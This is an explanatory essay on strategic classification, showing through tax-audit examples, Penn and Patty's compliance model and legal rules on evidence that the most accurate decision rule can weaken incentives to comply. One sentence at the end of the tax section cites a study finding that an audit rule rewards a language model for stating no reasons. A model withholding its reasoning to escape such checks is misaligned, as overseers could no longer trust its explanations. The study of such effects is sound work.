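# When Accurate Classifiers Punish Compliance and Reward Gaming of the Rule

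## Judging agents who respond to the rule

A classification rule uses what a decision-maker can observe about people, firms or computer programs to sort them into two groups that are treated differently. Banks use such rules to grant loans, universities to admit students, and tax offices to choose whom to audit. Designers usually judge a rule by its accuracy, the share of cases it classifies correctly. But the people being classified often know roughly how the rule works, and some change their behavior because of it. Computer scientists, economists and political scientists have modeled this response. In several of their models, the rule with the fewest errors gives people only weak reasons to behave as the designer wants, and in some it gives them reasons not to.

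### A tax office with 400 audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) cannot check every tax return, so it must predict which ones are worth checking. According to *Algorithmic Fairness and Vertical Equity* (2022), the algorithmic part of its selection has historically been a classifier that predicts misreporting. *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* (2025) describes how the agency now uses machine learning to pick out high-risk returns. Better predictions find more evasion. In *Refining Public Policies with Machine Learning*, Battaglini, Guiso and colleagues used Italian data to estimate that replacing the least promising 10% of audits with ones picked by an algorithm would raise detected evasion by up to 38%.

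The prospect of an audit also deters some people from cheating. *Optimal Tax Audits Using Predictions* (Caspi, Goldin and colleagues, 2024) therefore counts deterrence in the value of an extra audit, separately from the revenue the audit should recover and the costs it imposes. Deterrence is hard to measure. In 1999, *IRS' Return Selection Process*, a report by the US Congress's auditors at GAO, noted that data on how audits affect voluntary compliance were not readily available. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), which proposes a selection method for the IRS, explicitly leaves deterrence out, partly because economic models of it assume a lot about what taxpayers know.

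Ignoring how agents respond to the rule can reverse the ranking of audit rules. *Optimal Hybrid Tax Enforcement* (Hämäläinen, Ferraz and Castillo Ramos, 2026) models a tax office that announces its audit rule before firms decide how much profit to declare. In an invented example, a thousand firms have profits spread evenly between zero and €100,000, and the tax is a flat 20%. A firm caught hiding profit pays one and a half times the tax it hid. The office can carry out 400 audits.

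Suppose the office audits 40% of returns at random. Hiding a euro of tax then costs a firm 60 cents on average (0.4 × 1.5), less than the euro it would owe, so every firm declares zero. The office catches 400 cheats and misses 600, so the rule is right 40% of the time as a detector of dishonest returns.

Now suppose the office audits two thirds of the returns that declare less than €60,000 and none of the rest. Below that line, hiding a euro costs a full euro on average, so the 600 firms with profits under €60,000 tell the truth, because the model assumes that firms lie only when they gain by it. The 400 richer firms all declare exactly €60,000, and nobody checks them. The office therefore audits only honest returns, and it is right only about the 200 honest firms it leaves alone, an accuracy of 20%. Yet it receives 600 honest returns, compared with none under random audits, and collects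 €8.4 million, compared with €6 million in back taxes and fines under the random rule.

No other way of allocating the 400 audits would be more accurate than the random rule. Keeping a firm honest takes two thirds of an audit, and auditing an honest firm is always a mistake if the aim is to find cheats.

The figures are invented, but Hämäläinen and colleagues derive a cutoff like the second rule's for an office that wants to lose as little tax as possible. Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Using Prediction Models to Design Tax Enforcement*, reach a related conclusion for an office that can predict each taxpayer's true income. The predictions raise revenue mainly by giving people reasons to declare, and using them to direct audits adds very little. The point also applies to software. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) shows that a checker that audits a language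 model's stated reasons in proportion to their claimed importance rewards the model for stating none.

### Scores, cuts and errors

*Classification in Equilibrium* (Penn and Patty, 2025) sets out a basic model whose vocabulary covers most of the field. An agent either complies or does not. Compliance is the conduct that the designer wants to encourage, and it has a cost that differs between agents and that only the agent knows. For some agents the cost is negative, so they would comply even with nothing at stake. The designer sees only a score, which the agent's conduct affects but does not fully determine, and decides whether to reward the agent based on that score alone. The IRS's Discriminant Inventory Function, which grades tax returns for audit, produces such a score. The stakes, written r, are how much better off an agent is with the reward than without it.

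The tax office had one advantage over this designer: it could learn the truth through an audit and fine only the firms that lied. In the basic model nobody learns the truth, so an honest agent with an unlucky score loses.

The example used throughout comes from Penn (2025), *Optimal classification with endogenous behavior*. Scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 1 for agents who comply and on 0 for those who don't. The stakes are 5. Costs also follow a bell curve, centred on 0.75, so about 23% of agents would comply unprompted.

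The simplest rules use a threshold, or cut. A positive threshold rule rewards scores above the cut, and a negative threshold rule rewards scores below it. A two-cut rule rewards only a middle band of scores, or everything except that band. Whatever the rule, crossing what agents did with what they got yields four cells, which together make up the confusion matrix. Here it is for a positive threshold at 0, supposing for the moment that 600 agents out of 1,000 comply whatever the rule:

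| | Reward | No reward |
|---|---|---|
| Complied | 505 (true positives) | 95 (false negatives) |
| Did not comply | 200 (false positives) | 200 (true negatives) |

The true positive rate is the share of compliers who get the reward, here 505 out of 600, or 84%. The false positive rate is the share of non-compliers who get it, here 50%. An agent's incentive depends on the difference between the two rates, called the reward gap and written Δ. The compliance rate is 60%. Accuracy is the share of all 1,000 agents classified correctly, which is about 70% (505 compliers who get the reward and 200 non-compliers who don't).

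If 900 agents complied instead of 600, the same cut would have the same true and false positive rates, but accuracy would rise to 81%. Sorting is easier when most agents are alike, so a designer who can shift the compliance rate can raise accuracy without reading scores any better. This works in either direction, since a population in which almost nobody complies is also easy to sort.

Nearly every result also depends on the likelihood ratio of a score, which is how many times likelier that score is from an agent who complied than from one who did not. In Penn's example, a score of 2 is about 4.5 times likelier under compliance, a score of 0.5 is equally likely either way, and a score of −1 is about 4.5 times likelier under non-compliance. If 60% of agents comply, an agent who scores 2 has an 87% chance of having complied, and one who scores −1 has a 25% chance. Penn and Patty assume that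 the ratio always rises with the score, so a higher score is always better evidence of compliance. Statisticians call this the monotone likelihood ratio property. The assumption is mild for many measurements, but it can fail. For example, if forgers aim for perfection, a flawless set of accounts may be worse evidence of compliance than a slightly untidy one.

### Complying, gaming and doing nothing

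So far agents have had only two options. In practice there is usually a third, which is to manipulate the score. Suppose a tax office is more lenient with firms that report research expenses. A firm that declares its full profit complies. A firm that only hides profit counts here as doing nothing. A firm that hides profit and also books ordinary expenses as research is gaming the rule, because it improves its score without doing what the score is meant to indicate. Hämäläinen and colleagues build their main model around this double misreport.

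Penn and Patty let each agent game the rule, which they call cheating, using a fixed fraction of the resources that agent would need to comply. In one of their examples, the fraction is 40%, and the average score is 0 for doing nothing, 1.75 for cheating and 2 for complying. The designer counts cheats as non-compliers, but cheating still changes the problem because some agents who would otherwise have complied now cheat, and because the scores of non-compliers rise towards those of compliers.

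Gaming and compliance can be hard to tell apart from outside. Penn mentions people who become more creditworthy because they want a good credit score, which is compliance. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, mention bank customers who change their payment patterns to get a favorable prediction, which they count as manipulation. Both groups may be doing much the same thing, but the change is compliance only if it makes default less likely.

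### Fixed and chosen labels

The label is the fact the designer is trying to predict, and sometimes it is fixed before anyone announces a rule. In *Strategic Classification*, Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015) start from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do well at school. If a school used the number of books to decide admissions, parents would soon buy books that nobody reads. These purchases would do nothing for the child, so Hardt and colleagues measure accuracy against the household as it was before the parents bought the books.

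When the label is fixed, the designer can often correct for the response. Suppose the school wants children from homes with at least 200 books, and parents will buy up to 100 more to get a place. If the school raises its threshold to 300, it admits exactly the children it wanted. Parents spend a lot of money on books, but the share of suitable children doesn't change. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method that comes arbitrarily close to the best achievable accuracy for a broad class of such costs. They also prove that for costs in general, even approximating the best rule is computationally intractable.

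Whether a taxpayer reported honestly is a different sort of fact, because the taxpayer decides it after learning the rule. The tax office above had the same thousand firms under both rules, but got 600 honest returns under one and none under the other. When agents choose their labels, the designer's rule helps determine the truth against which the designer measures the rule's errors. The designer can no longer move the bar to undo the agents' response, because that response is now part of what the designer wants to know.

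Some labels don't fit either description well. Kehrenberg and colleagues discuss American school districts that predict which pupils will fail to graduate and then spend money to help them. The prediction changes the outcome, as the districts hope, although the pupils may never have heard of the prediction. The results on incentives concern agents who know the rule and take it into account when choosing how to act.

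### Who moves first

In Penn and Patty's model, each agent first learns what compliance would cost. The designer then announces a rule, and the agent decides what to do. The agent's score depends on that decision and some luck. Finally, the designer gives or withholds the reward exactly as announced. Economists call this a Stackelberg game, in which one side moves first and the other responds with full knowledge of that move.

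Commitment means that the designer announces the rule first and applies it exactly as announced after agents have acted, even when doing so looks foolish. In the tax example, the office has promised to audit two thirds of the returns below €60,000. Once the returns come in, it knows that all of those are honest and that all 400 dishonest returns declare exactly €60,000. If it broke its promise and moved its 400 audits to the dishonest returns, it would catch every cheat, disturb no honest firm and reach 100% accuracy. But the next year, firms would expect it to do the same and would see that declaring zero was safe. If the office keeps its promise, honesty is the best choice for any firm with profits below €60,000, so the rule is incentive-compatible for those firms.

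Agents also have to know the rule, at least roughly. Tax agencies mostly keep their criteria secret, but Italy disclosed them to small businesses. Under its Sector Studies, the revenue agency gave each firm software that used a statistical model to compute its expected revenue. A firm that declared at least that much was exempt from the audits that the system triggered. Di Gregorio, Paradisi and Sartori (2024), in *Audit Rule Disclosure and Tax Compliance*, studied more than 26 million of these files and found a sharp spike of declarations just above the computed figure. When a reform from 2011 onwards increased the benefit of being above that figure, firms that had been declaring less moved up towards it and firms that had been declaring more moved down. Reported profits in the affected sectors rose by 16.2% over six years, so the state gained on balance. Firms clearly understood this rule,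 but there is little evidence on what taxpayers know about audit risk in general. A model that assumes everyone calculates correctly will overstate the response wherever the rule is obscure.

### Where the models come from

The oldest of the three lines of work is economic. Michael Spence (1973) asked when an employer can learn something about a worker's ability from their education, and Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz (1976) asked how insurers can offer contracts that lead careful and careless customers to choose differently. The second arrangement, in which the uninformed side sets the terms first, is called screening. Strategic classification began with Hardt and colleagues, who modeled classification as a game between a leader and a follower and kept the label fixed. Brückner and Scheffer had already used games of that form in machine learning to study adversaries who tamper with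 the data an algorithm learns from.

Performative prediction, which Juan Perdomo and others introduced in 2020, includes strategic classification as a special case, as *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes. It allows a deployed model to change the data in any way, features and labels included. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, trace the idea to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would change the economy it described and so make itself inaccurate. The field distinguishes performatively stable rules, which are the best for the data they themselves produce, from performatively optimal rules, which no other rule would outperform when each is judged on the data it produces. Accuracy has since turned out to be the lesser problem, because Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability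 of Performative, Social Events*, proved that accurate predictions are always possible, however they influence events, but are often undesirable.

All of this resembles Goodhart's law (named after the British economist Charles Goodhart), the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The later results show that the damage can occur without anyone gaming the measure. Kehrenberg and colleagues point out that drivers who follow a navigation app onto the fastest road and clog it are not manipulating anything. In Penn's model, agents cannot game the score, which remains as good a guide to conduct as it was before, and the designer foresees every response. Even so, the most accurate rule can still reward low scores and so discourage compliance.

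## The incentive a rule creates

An agent deciding whether to comply compares two gambles. Complying brings the reward with a probability equal to the true positive rate (TPR) and costs the agent some amount c. Not complying brings it with a probability equal to the false positive rate (FPR) and costs nothing. Since having the reward is worth r more than not having it, the agent complies if

c ≤ r × (TPR − FPR) = rΔ.

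If F(x) is the share of agents with a cost of x or less, the compliance rate is F(rΔ). The rule affects this rate only through the reward gap Δ, which Penn and Patty call the agent's incentives.

Suppose the designer in Penn's example rewards scores above 0.5. Compliers score 1 on average, and 69.1% of them are rewarded. Non-compliers score 0 on average, and 30.9% of them are rewarded. The reward gap is 0.383, so with stakes of 5, agents gain from complying at any cost up to 5 × 0.383, or 1.91. Costs average 0.75 with a standard deviation of 1, so 1.91 is 1.16 standard deviations above the average, and about 88% of agents have costs low enough to comply. If the rule made no mistakes, the gap would be 1 and nearly everyone would comply. If rewards were assigned by lottery, the gap would be zero and only the 23% who comply without an incentive would comply.

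### Both kinds of error weaken the incentive

False negatives weaken the incentive to comply by making compliance less rewarding, and false positives weaken it by making non-compliance more rewarding. A percentage point of either error has the same effect. With the cut at 0.5, about 31% of compliers miss the reward and about 31% of non-compliers get it. If an appeals process that helped only compliers halved the first figure, the gap between the two groups' chances of reward would rise from 0.38 to 0.54, and compliance would rise from 88% to 97%. Spot checks that caught only non-compliers would have the same effect if they halved the second figure.

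The two reforms have very different effects on accuracy. Out of 1,000 agents, 878 comply and 122 don't. Before anyone changes their behavior, the appeals process corrects about 135 decisions and the spot checks only about 19. Accuracy weights each error rate by the number of agents it applies to, but the incentive weights the two rates equally however many agents comply, because each agent compares what would happen if they complied with what would happen if they didn't.

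Likewise, convicting innocent people weakens deterrence, even though it can look tough on crime, because people gain less from obeying the law if they may be punished anyway.

### The cut that maximizes compliance

More agents comply as Δ rises, whatever their costs, so a designer who wants the most compliance needs the rule with the largest Δ. Rewarding a narrow band of scores adds the share of compliers who score in it to the true positive rate, and the share of non-compliers who score in it to the false positive rate. Δ rises if the first share is larger, that is, if the likelihood ratio in that band is above one. The best rule for compliance therefore rewards exactly those scores that are more likely under compliance than under non-compliance. If the likelihood ratio rises with the score, this rule is a positive threshold placed where the ratio equals one. In Penn's example, that point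 is 0.5, halfway between the two averages.

A designer who knows what scores each kind of conduct produces can find the best cutoff without knowing the stakes, the distribution of costs or the compliance rate.

### Courts, negligence and crime

Economists studying courts derived this result well before it appeared in work on algorithms. In common-law countries, a plaintiff in a civil case usually must show that a claim is more likely true than not, a standard called the preponderance of evidence. Demougin and Fluet (2002) showed in *Preponderance of Evidence* that this standard gives people the strongest incentive to take care, even when the parties have unequal access to evidence and distort it.

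The mechanism is easier to follow in a later model from *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* (Demougin and Fluet, 2004). People choose between high and low care, and the private cost of care varies from person to person. Low care makes accidents more likely. After an accident, a court sees imperfect evidence about the injurer's care and decides whether the injurer must pay. A potential injurer's incentive to take care depends on how much low care raises the chance of having to pay. The court maximizes that increase by finding negligence whenever the accident and the other evidence, taken together, are more likely under low care than under high care.

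The accident itself is part of the evidence. If careless surgeons harm four patients in a hundred and careful ones harm two, an accident favors carelessness by two to one. A surgeon should then escape liability only if the remaining evidence favors care by more than two to one.

Demougin and Fluet assume that taking care is always worthwhile for society and that injurers cannot afford to pay for all the harm they cause. Some people would therefore remain careless even if courts never erred, and stronger deterrence is always desirable. The court must also disregard how common carelessness is among people like the defendant. The common law's limits on admissible evidence help it do this.

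The legal scholar Louis Kaplow objects to calling this the preponderance standard, because a judge who asks whether a claim is more likely true than not should normally start from how common the harmful conduct is. *Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow 2013) explains that under the preponderance standard, the likelihood ratio of the evidence must exceed the prior odds that the act was harmless. If one in ten such acts is harmful, those odds are nine to one, so the evidence must be more than nine times as likely if the act was harmful as if it was harmless. For deterrence alone, the evidence need only be more likely if the act was harmful. Demougin and Fluet tell their court to start each case at even odds, so the dispute is partly about terminology. But a court that took "more likely than not" literally would demand much stronger evidence against rare wrongs than deterrence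 requires.

Kaplow's other objection concerns people who were never going to do anything harmful. A shop that cuts its prices to attract customers may look like a firm trying to bankrupt its rivals. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) adds the example of doctors who avoid high-risk patients for fear of being sued. In the model in *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012), some people can commit a harmful act, others can only commit a harmless one that resembles it, and anyone can avoid punishment by doing nothing. Mistaken punishment therefore does harm of its own by discouraging useful activity.

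In that model, lowering the evidence threshold deters some harmful acts and chills some harmless ones. At the best threshold, the likelihood ratio equals the marginal loss from chilling divided by the marginal gain from deterrence, and this value may be above or below one. Raising the threshold can increase the number of people wrongly punished, because more people resume the harmless activity and risk being punished by mistake. When Kaplow removes the harmless acts, so that the only alternative to harm is inaction that may be mistaken for it, he recovers the threshold of one. Agents in Penn's model can't stay out of the system either, whereas a real borrower can by never applying for a loan.

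The threshold also moves if agents care about their reputation. Deffains and Fluet (2012) found that when injurers have a reputation to protect, a standard stricter than preponderance produces the most compliance. The basic model assumes that the stakes are the same under every rule, but how much a verdict damages someone's reputation may depend on how strong the evidence had to be.

*Fair Prediction with Endogenous Behavior* (Jung, Kannan and colleagues, 2020) brought the result into the debate on algorithmic fairness. In its model, people decide whether to commit a crime by weighing the proceeds against a legal alternative and the risk of punishment. These prospects differ between groups. For example, one group may have better access to legal jobs. An adjudicator sees a noisy signal of each person's conduct and aims to minimize crime.

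The adjudicator does best by applying the same threshold to every group and convicting whenever a guilty person would be at least as likely as an innocent one to produce the signal. A group's crime rate helps predict whether a member is guilty, but no individual controls it, so using it to decide guilt would only make punishment depend less on what each person did. With a common threshold, the risk of conviction for innocent people and the chance of acquittal for guilty people are the same in every group.

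This rule can convict people who are probably innocent. Guilty and innocent people are equally likely to produce a signal exactly at the cut, so that signal doesn't change the odds of guilt. In a group where one person in ten commits the crime, someone at the cut is 90% likely to be innocent, but the rule convicts them. If conduct were fixed, an adjudicator seeking the fewest errors would acquit that person. Jung and colleagues' adjudicator counts wrongful convictions only through their effect on crime, whereas many people would consider them bad in themselves. The model is a better guide to what deters crime than to what a criminal court should do.

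Equal error rates also depend on the signal being equally informative for every group. Jung and colleagues show that the result can still hold under unequal policing, provided that the error rates are measured among the people the police inspect. But if the evidence were perfect for one group and noisy for another, the rule that minimizes crime would make errors only in the second. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, allow for such differences. They make the error rates equal by adding randomness to decisions, and then adjust the stakes until the groups comply equally often. As a result, the same decision may carry different consequences for members of different groups.

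### Why the most accurate cut lies elsewhere

Penn and Patty describe a designer's aims by assigning a value to each cell of the confusion matrix. A designer who wants accuracy places value on true positives and true negatives. A designer who wants compliance places value on true positives and false negatives, because both cells contain people who complied, whether or not they got the reward.

In Penn's example, lowering the cut from the compliance-maximizing 0.5 to 0.4 raises accuracy from 69.1% to 71.7% but reduces compliance from 87.8% to 87.6%. The lower cut rewards an additional 3.4% of compliers and 3.6% of non-compliers. The gap between the two groups' reward rates shrinks by only 0.2 percentage points, so behavior hardly changes. Accuracy rises because there are 878 compliers and only 122 non-compliers, so the new rewards go to about 30 compliers and 4 non-compliers.

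The general version takes a little calculus. Write π for the compliance rate, g₁ for the density of compliers' scores at the cut, and g₀ for the density of non-compliers' scores there. TNR, the true negative rate, is the share of non-compliers who don't get the reward. Accuracy is then

π × TPR + (1 − π) × TNR.

Raising the cut slightly has two effects. It changes how many agents comply, and it withdraws the reward from agents who score near the cut. At the compliance-maximizing cut the first effect is zero, because compliance is at its peak and a small move leaves it almost unchanged. The second effect is a gain of (1 − π)g₀ from non-compliers who now correctly miss the reward, minus a loss of πg₁ from compliers who now wrongly miss it. The two densities are equal at this cut, since the likelihood ratio is one. The slope of accuracy is therefore

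(1 − 2π) × g₀.

In the example, the slope is (1 − 2 × 0.878) × 0.352, or about −0.27. It is negative whenever more than half of agents comply, which means a slightly more lenient rule is more accurate. If fewer than half comply, it is positive and a slightly stricter rule is more accurate. The slope is zero only if exactly half comply, so the same cut can serve both aims only in that case.

In Penn's model, a designer who wants accuracy lowers the cut only to about −0.1. If 88% of agents complied regardless of the rule, the most accurate cut would be about −1.5, but the designer foresees that agents would have little reason to comply with a cut that nearly everyone clears. At −0.1, the reward gap is 0.864 − 0.540 = 0.325, so complying is worthwhile at costs up to 1.62, and about 81% of agents comply. The rule classifies 86% of compliers correctly but only 46% of non-compliers, so its accuracy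 is 0.81 × 0.864 + 0.19 × 0.460, or 79%. Lowering the cut further would still correct more decisions about existing compliers, but it would also lose compliers faster, and each agent who stops complying tends to add to the errors because the rule classifies non-compliers less accurately.

| Rule | True positive rate | False positive rate | Δ | Highest cost at which agents comply | Compliance | Accuracy |
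|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward scores above 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.383 | 1.91 | 88% | 69% |
| Reward scores above −0.1 | 86.4% | 54.0% | 0.325 | 1.62 | 81% | 79% |
| Reward nobody | 0% | 0% | 0 | 0 | 23% | 77% |
| Reward everybody | 100% | 100% | 0 | 0 | 23% | 23% |

Moving the cut from 0.5 to −0.1 gives the designer about 96 more correct decisions per 1,000 agents but about 69 fewer compliers. Whether that is an improvement depends on how much compliance is worth. More troubling, rewarding nobody lowers accuracy by less than two percentage points relative to the best positive cut, but it lowers compliance from 81% to 23%. Judged by accuracy alone, a rule that persuades most agents to comply is barely better than no incentive, and in this example a rule that rewards low scores is more accurate than either.

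### How general the conflict is

Patty and Penn (2025), in *Accuracy Is (Generically) Bad For Compliance*, prove that accuracy and compliance almost always call for different rules. They hold the scores and stakes fixed and consider families of cost distributions described by a few adjustable numbers, such as an average and a spread. The distributions under which exactly half of agents comply at the compliance-maximizing cut form a finitely shy set, which means that picking the adjustable numbers at random would produce such a distribution with probability zero. The rules differ because the best cut for compliance doesn't depend on how many agents comply, while the best cut for accuracy does.

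The theorem applies only if averaging the parameters of two distributions in the family also averages the distributions themselves. Bell curves don't meet this condition, because a mixture of two bell curves with different averages is not a bell curve. So the theorem as written doesn't cover the costs in Penn's example. Its conclusion still holds there, because with bell-curve costs, exactly half of agents comply only if the average cost equals rΔ, which is 1.91 at the compliance-maximizing cut, and a randomly chosen average would almost never equal that value.

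The two aims can coincide only if half of agents comply, but even then they may conflict. If the average cost were 1.91 instead of 0.75, the cut at 0.5 would produce 50% compliance and 69% accuracy, and small changes to the cut would only reduce accuracy. But just 3% of agents would comply without an incentive, so a rule that rewarded nobody would classify 97% of them correctly.

Demougin and Fluet found the same condition in 2004. They showed that if society gives any weight to judicial error as such, the best negligence rule no longer maximizes deterrence, except when exactly half of potential injurers take care. They also explained whether the rule becomes more lenient or stricter. Any incentive weaker than the maximum can come from either a lenient rule or a strict one. In Penn's example, a lenient cut at −0.1 and a strict cut at 1.1 both have a gap of 0.325 and produce 81% compliance.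 The lenient cut is 79% accurate and the strict one only 54%, because most agents comply and the strict cut denies most of them the reward.

In Demougin and Fluet's model, courts should likewise favor whichever side is, before anyone hears the evidence, more likely to be right. If most people take care, the victim should have to prove negligence by more than a bare preponderance, and if most don't, the injurer should have to prove care. They suggest this may be why courts in continental Europe demand more certainty in civil cases, and shift the burden of proof more often, than common-law courts do.

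Patty and Penn's theorem assumes that the principal commits to a rule before the agent acts, which they concede is often unrealistic. In many standard models where the principal decides on the reward afterward, pursuing accuracy and pursuing compliance lead to the same strategy. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the conflict between these aims is. In Penn's example, the best positive cut for accuracy reduces compliance by seven percentage points. If agents' costs instead averaged 1 and varied ten times as widely, the best cuts for accuracy and compliance would still differ, at about 0.36 and 0.5, but choosing the more accurate one would reduce compliance by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Few agents in that population have costs close enough to the margin for a slightly weaker incentive to change what they do.

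## Evidence that predicts conduct and evidence that conduct leaves

The score in Penn's example depends on what the agent has just done. Banks, courts and tax offices usually also know facts that a person's current conduct can't change, such as age, past convictions or line of work. We call these facts "records", and we use "traces" for the evidence that conduct leaves, such as receipts, fingerprints and camera footage.

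Evidence that predicts conduct and evidence that conduct leaves can both make a rule more accurate, but only the second kind adds to the reward gap. Suppose 500 agents have good records and 95% of them comply, while another 500 have bad records and only 5% of them comply. A rule that rewards only agents with good records is right 95% of the time. But it gives no agent an incentive to comply, because the reward depends only on the agent's record, which is already fixed. The rule's confusion matrix is misleading here, because it shows 95% of compliers getting the reward and only 5% of non-compliers. Measuring the incentive requires comparing the two choices for the same agent, with the record held fixed.

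### When the record outweighs the score

Decision-makers usually combine the two kinds of evidence. In Penn's example, a score of s is e^(s − 0.5) times as likely from a complier as from a non-complier. If an agent's record puts the chance of compliance at 95%, the odds of compliance are 19 to 1 before anyone looks at the score. A designer who takes conduct as given and wants the fewest errors should then withhold the reward only for scores below 0.5 − ln 19, or about −2.4, which are more than 19 times as likely from a non-complier as from a complier.

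| Chance of compliance, judging by the record | Most accurate cut | Chance of reward if the agent complies | Chance of reward if not | Δ | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.4 | 0.7% | 0.03% | 0.007 | 95% |
| 50% | 0.5 | 69.1% | 30.9% | 0.383 | 69% |
| 60% | 0.1 | 81.7% | 46.2% | 0.355 | 71% |
| 80% | −0.9 | 97.0% | 81.2% | 0.158 | 81% |
| 95% | −2.4 | 99.97% | 99.3% | 0.007 | 95% |

A weak record barely reduces the incentive to comply, but a strong one nearly eliminates it. With stakes of 5, a gap of 0.007 makes compliance worthwhile only at costs up to about 0.035, compared with 1.91 at the cut that maximizes compliance. Rewarding every agent with a 95% record would be right 95% of the time, and also using the scores would get only about one more decision in 10,000 right.

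Most of the damage occurs among agents with bad records. If their costs follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and 5% of them comply under the most accurate rule, their costs average about 1.68. If the designer ignored their records and put the cut at 0.5, 59% of them would comply, but accuracy would fall from 95% to 69%. The record predicts their conduct so well partly because the rule gives them no reason to behave differently. Among agents with good records, the same change would raise compliance only from 95% to nearly 100%.

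The cutoff that maximizes compliance therefore doesn't depend on a person's record. But if the score is more informative about some people than others, a record can help the designer interpret a trace. For example, an unsteady walk is weaker evidence that a driver has been drinking if the driver has a history of poor balance.

### Character evidence

American courts restrict the use of a person's past misdeeds to show that they probably misbehaved again. The Supreme Court gave the usual reason in *Michelson v. United States* (1948), quoted in *A New Baseline for Character Evidence* (2023), which is that character is relevant but weighs "too much with the jury." Goode (2024) would abolish the restriction in civil cases because it keeps out evidence that jurors ought to consider.

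In *Character Evidence and the Object of Trial* (2001), the legal scholar Chris Sanchirico gave a reason to exclude character evidence even if jurors weighed it perfectly. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher set out his argument in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (2012). Trials exist at least partly to influence what people do outside court, and they do this by making people who break the law more likely to be punished than people who obey it. But when someone is deciding whether to commit a crime, their character and any evidence of it that a prosecutor might use are already settled. The more the verdict depends on that evidence, the less it depends on the person's decision, and the less reason they have to obey the law.

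For the same reason, the negligence rule that best deters carelessness ignores how common it is. Demougin and Fluet (2007), in *Rules of Proof, Courts, and Incentives*, would also have courts disregard a defendant's reputation and involvement in similar cases, even though courts would then make more errors.

Each step of Sanchirico's argument has limits. Some decisions aren't meant to influence earlier conduct. Kaplow compares the burden of proof with a doctor's decision whether to operate, which should weigh how likely the disease is against the benefits and harms of surgery. He considers the analogy fairly close for legal rules that regulate future conduct, but much less close for rules meant to influence people before they act. A surgeon should consider a patient's family history because the rule for when to operate doesn't affect whether the patient has a tumor, so the label, in the terms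 used earlier, is fixed.

A record also does not always weaken the incentive, because its effect depends on how much proof the court demands. Suppose low scores are evidence of guilt and a jury convicts only if it is 95% sure. If the jury starts from even odds, it convicts only people who score below −2.4, so the gap is again 0.007. If a bad record makes the jury 95% sure before it sees the score, it convicts on any score that points towards guilt, so the cutoff rises to 0.5 and the gap to 0.383. Character evidence can thus strengthen deterrence for people with bad records by offsetting a strict standard of proof, but the jury would convict 31% of the people in this group who had obeyed the law.

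Schrag and Scotchmer (1994), in *Crime and Prejudice*, had already modeled both possibilities. Jurors who consider wrongful convictions at least as bad as wrongful acquittals acquit more readily than is best for deterrence. Jurors prejudiced against habitual criminals worry less about convicting them wrongly, which can also weaken deterrence.

Finally, an agent's character is fixed only for the current decision, which can still affect how the agent is judged later. Enoch and colleagues concede that if courts use character evidence, people with clean records have an extra reason to keep them clean. This incentive can be very strong. In the example above, agents with good records get the reward more than 99% of the time, and those with bad records less than 1%. If misconduct always came to light and ruined the record, an agent who misbehaved once would lose almost the full reward of 5 in every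 later round. The incentive is weak for agents whose records are already bad, because they rarely get the reward anyway.

The incentive also depends on how the record is made. Records provide strong incentives when they store traces of earlier conduct. But if the record consists of past verdicts that mostly followed earlier records, misconduct barely affects it. In that case, misbehaving makes an agent with a good record only 0.7 percentage points more likely to receive a bad verdict. Even if a good record were worth ten future rewards, the highest cost at which the agent complies would rise by only about 0.35.

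### The gatecrasher

Enoch and colleagues extend Sanchirico's argument from character evidence to statistical evidence. One of their examples is the paradox of the gatecrasher, which Schauer (2021), in *Statistical Evidence and the Problem of Specification*, credits to L. Jonathan Cohen. A thousand people attend a stadium event, but only ten bought tickets. The organizers sue one spectator, John, with no evidence except these numbers. It is 99% likely that he didn't pay, yet ruling against him on that basis seems wrong to most people, even if they would accept a videotape that was no more reliable.

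Before the event, John decides whether to buy a ticket. His choice has almost no effect on the percentage of spectators who pay. If the court will rule on that percentage alone, he will lose whether or not he pays, so the threat of a lawsuit gives him no reason to buy a ticket instead of climbing the fence.

Suppose a guard has watched the fence and correctly identifies 90% of the people who paid and 90% of those who didn't. If the court relied only on the guard, it would be right 90% of the time, and climbing the fence would raise John's chance of losing from 10% to 90%. Ruling against everyone would be right 99% of the time but would deter nobody. A court that wanted the fewest errors would still rule against everyone if it combined the two kinds of evidence. Even if the guard testified that John had paid, the odds that he was a gatecrasher would only fall from 99:1 to 11:1.

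Enoch and colleagues connect this to sensitivity, an idea from the theory of knowledge. A belief is sensitive if the person would probably not have held it had it been false. Someone who believes their lottery ticket lost because they read the winning numbers in the newspaper has a sensitive belief, but someone who believes it because of the odds does not, since they would believe the same thing if they had won. Likewise, a court that relies on the percentage of gatecrashers would have ruled against John even if he had paid.

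Enoch and colleagues think courts should value sensitivity for the incentives it creates, not for its own sake. If John would have won at trial had he paid, then he had a reason to pay before the event. They think a parent choosing a legal system for their children should clearly prefer one that convicts fewer innocent people to one whose verdicts rest on better grounds for knowledge. Sensitivity also explains how statistical evidence can still be a trace. A DNA match comes with an estimate of how rarely strangers match, but they count it as sensitive because an innocent person's DNA would very probably not have matched.

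They also accept that excluding good statistical evidence always reduces accuracy. Ahmed's *Accuracy and Statistical Evidence* disputes this with a model in which the authorities can punish only a fixed number of gatecrashers a year and may convict anyone whose guilt is more than 80% likely. The share of correct convictions then depends on how far the cases exceed 80%. If the evidence were a magic ten-sided die, where a roll of n meant that the defendant was guilty with probability n/10, only a 9 or a 10 would lead to conviction, and on average 95% of convictions would be correct. Eyewitnesses vary in reliability, and tests can identify the good ones. If cases that rest on eyewitnesses tend to exceed 80% by more than cases that rest on statistics, the authorities will make fewer mistakes by convicting only on eyewitness evidence.

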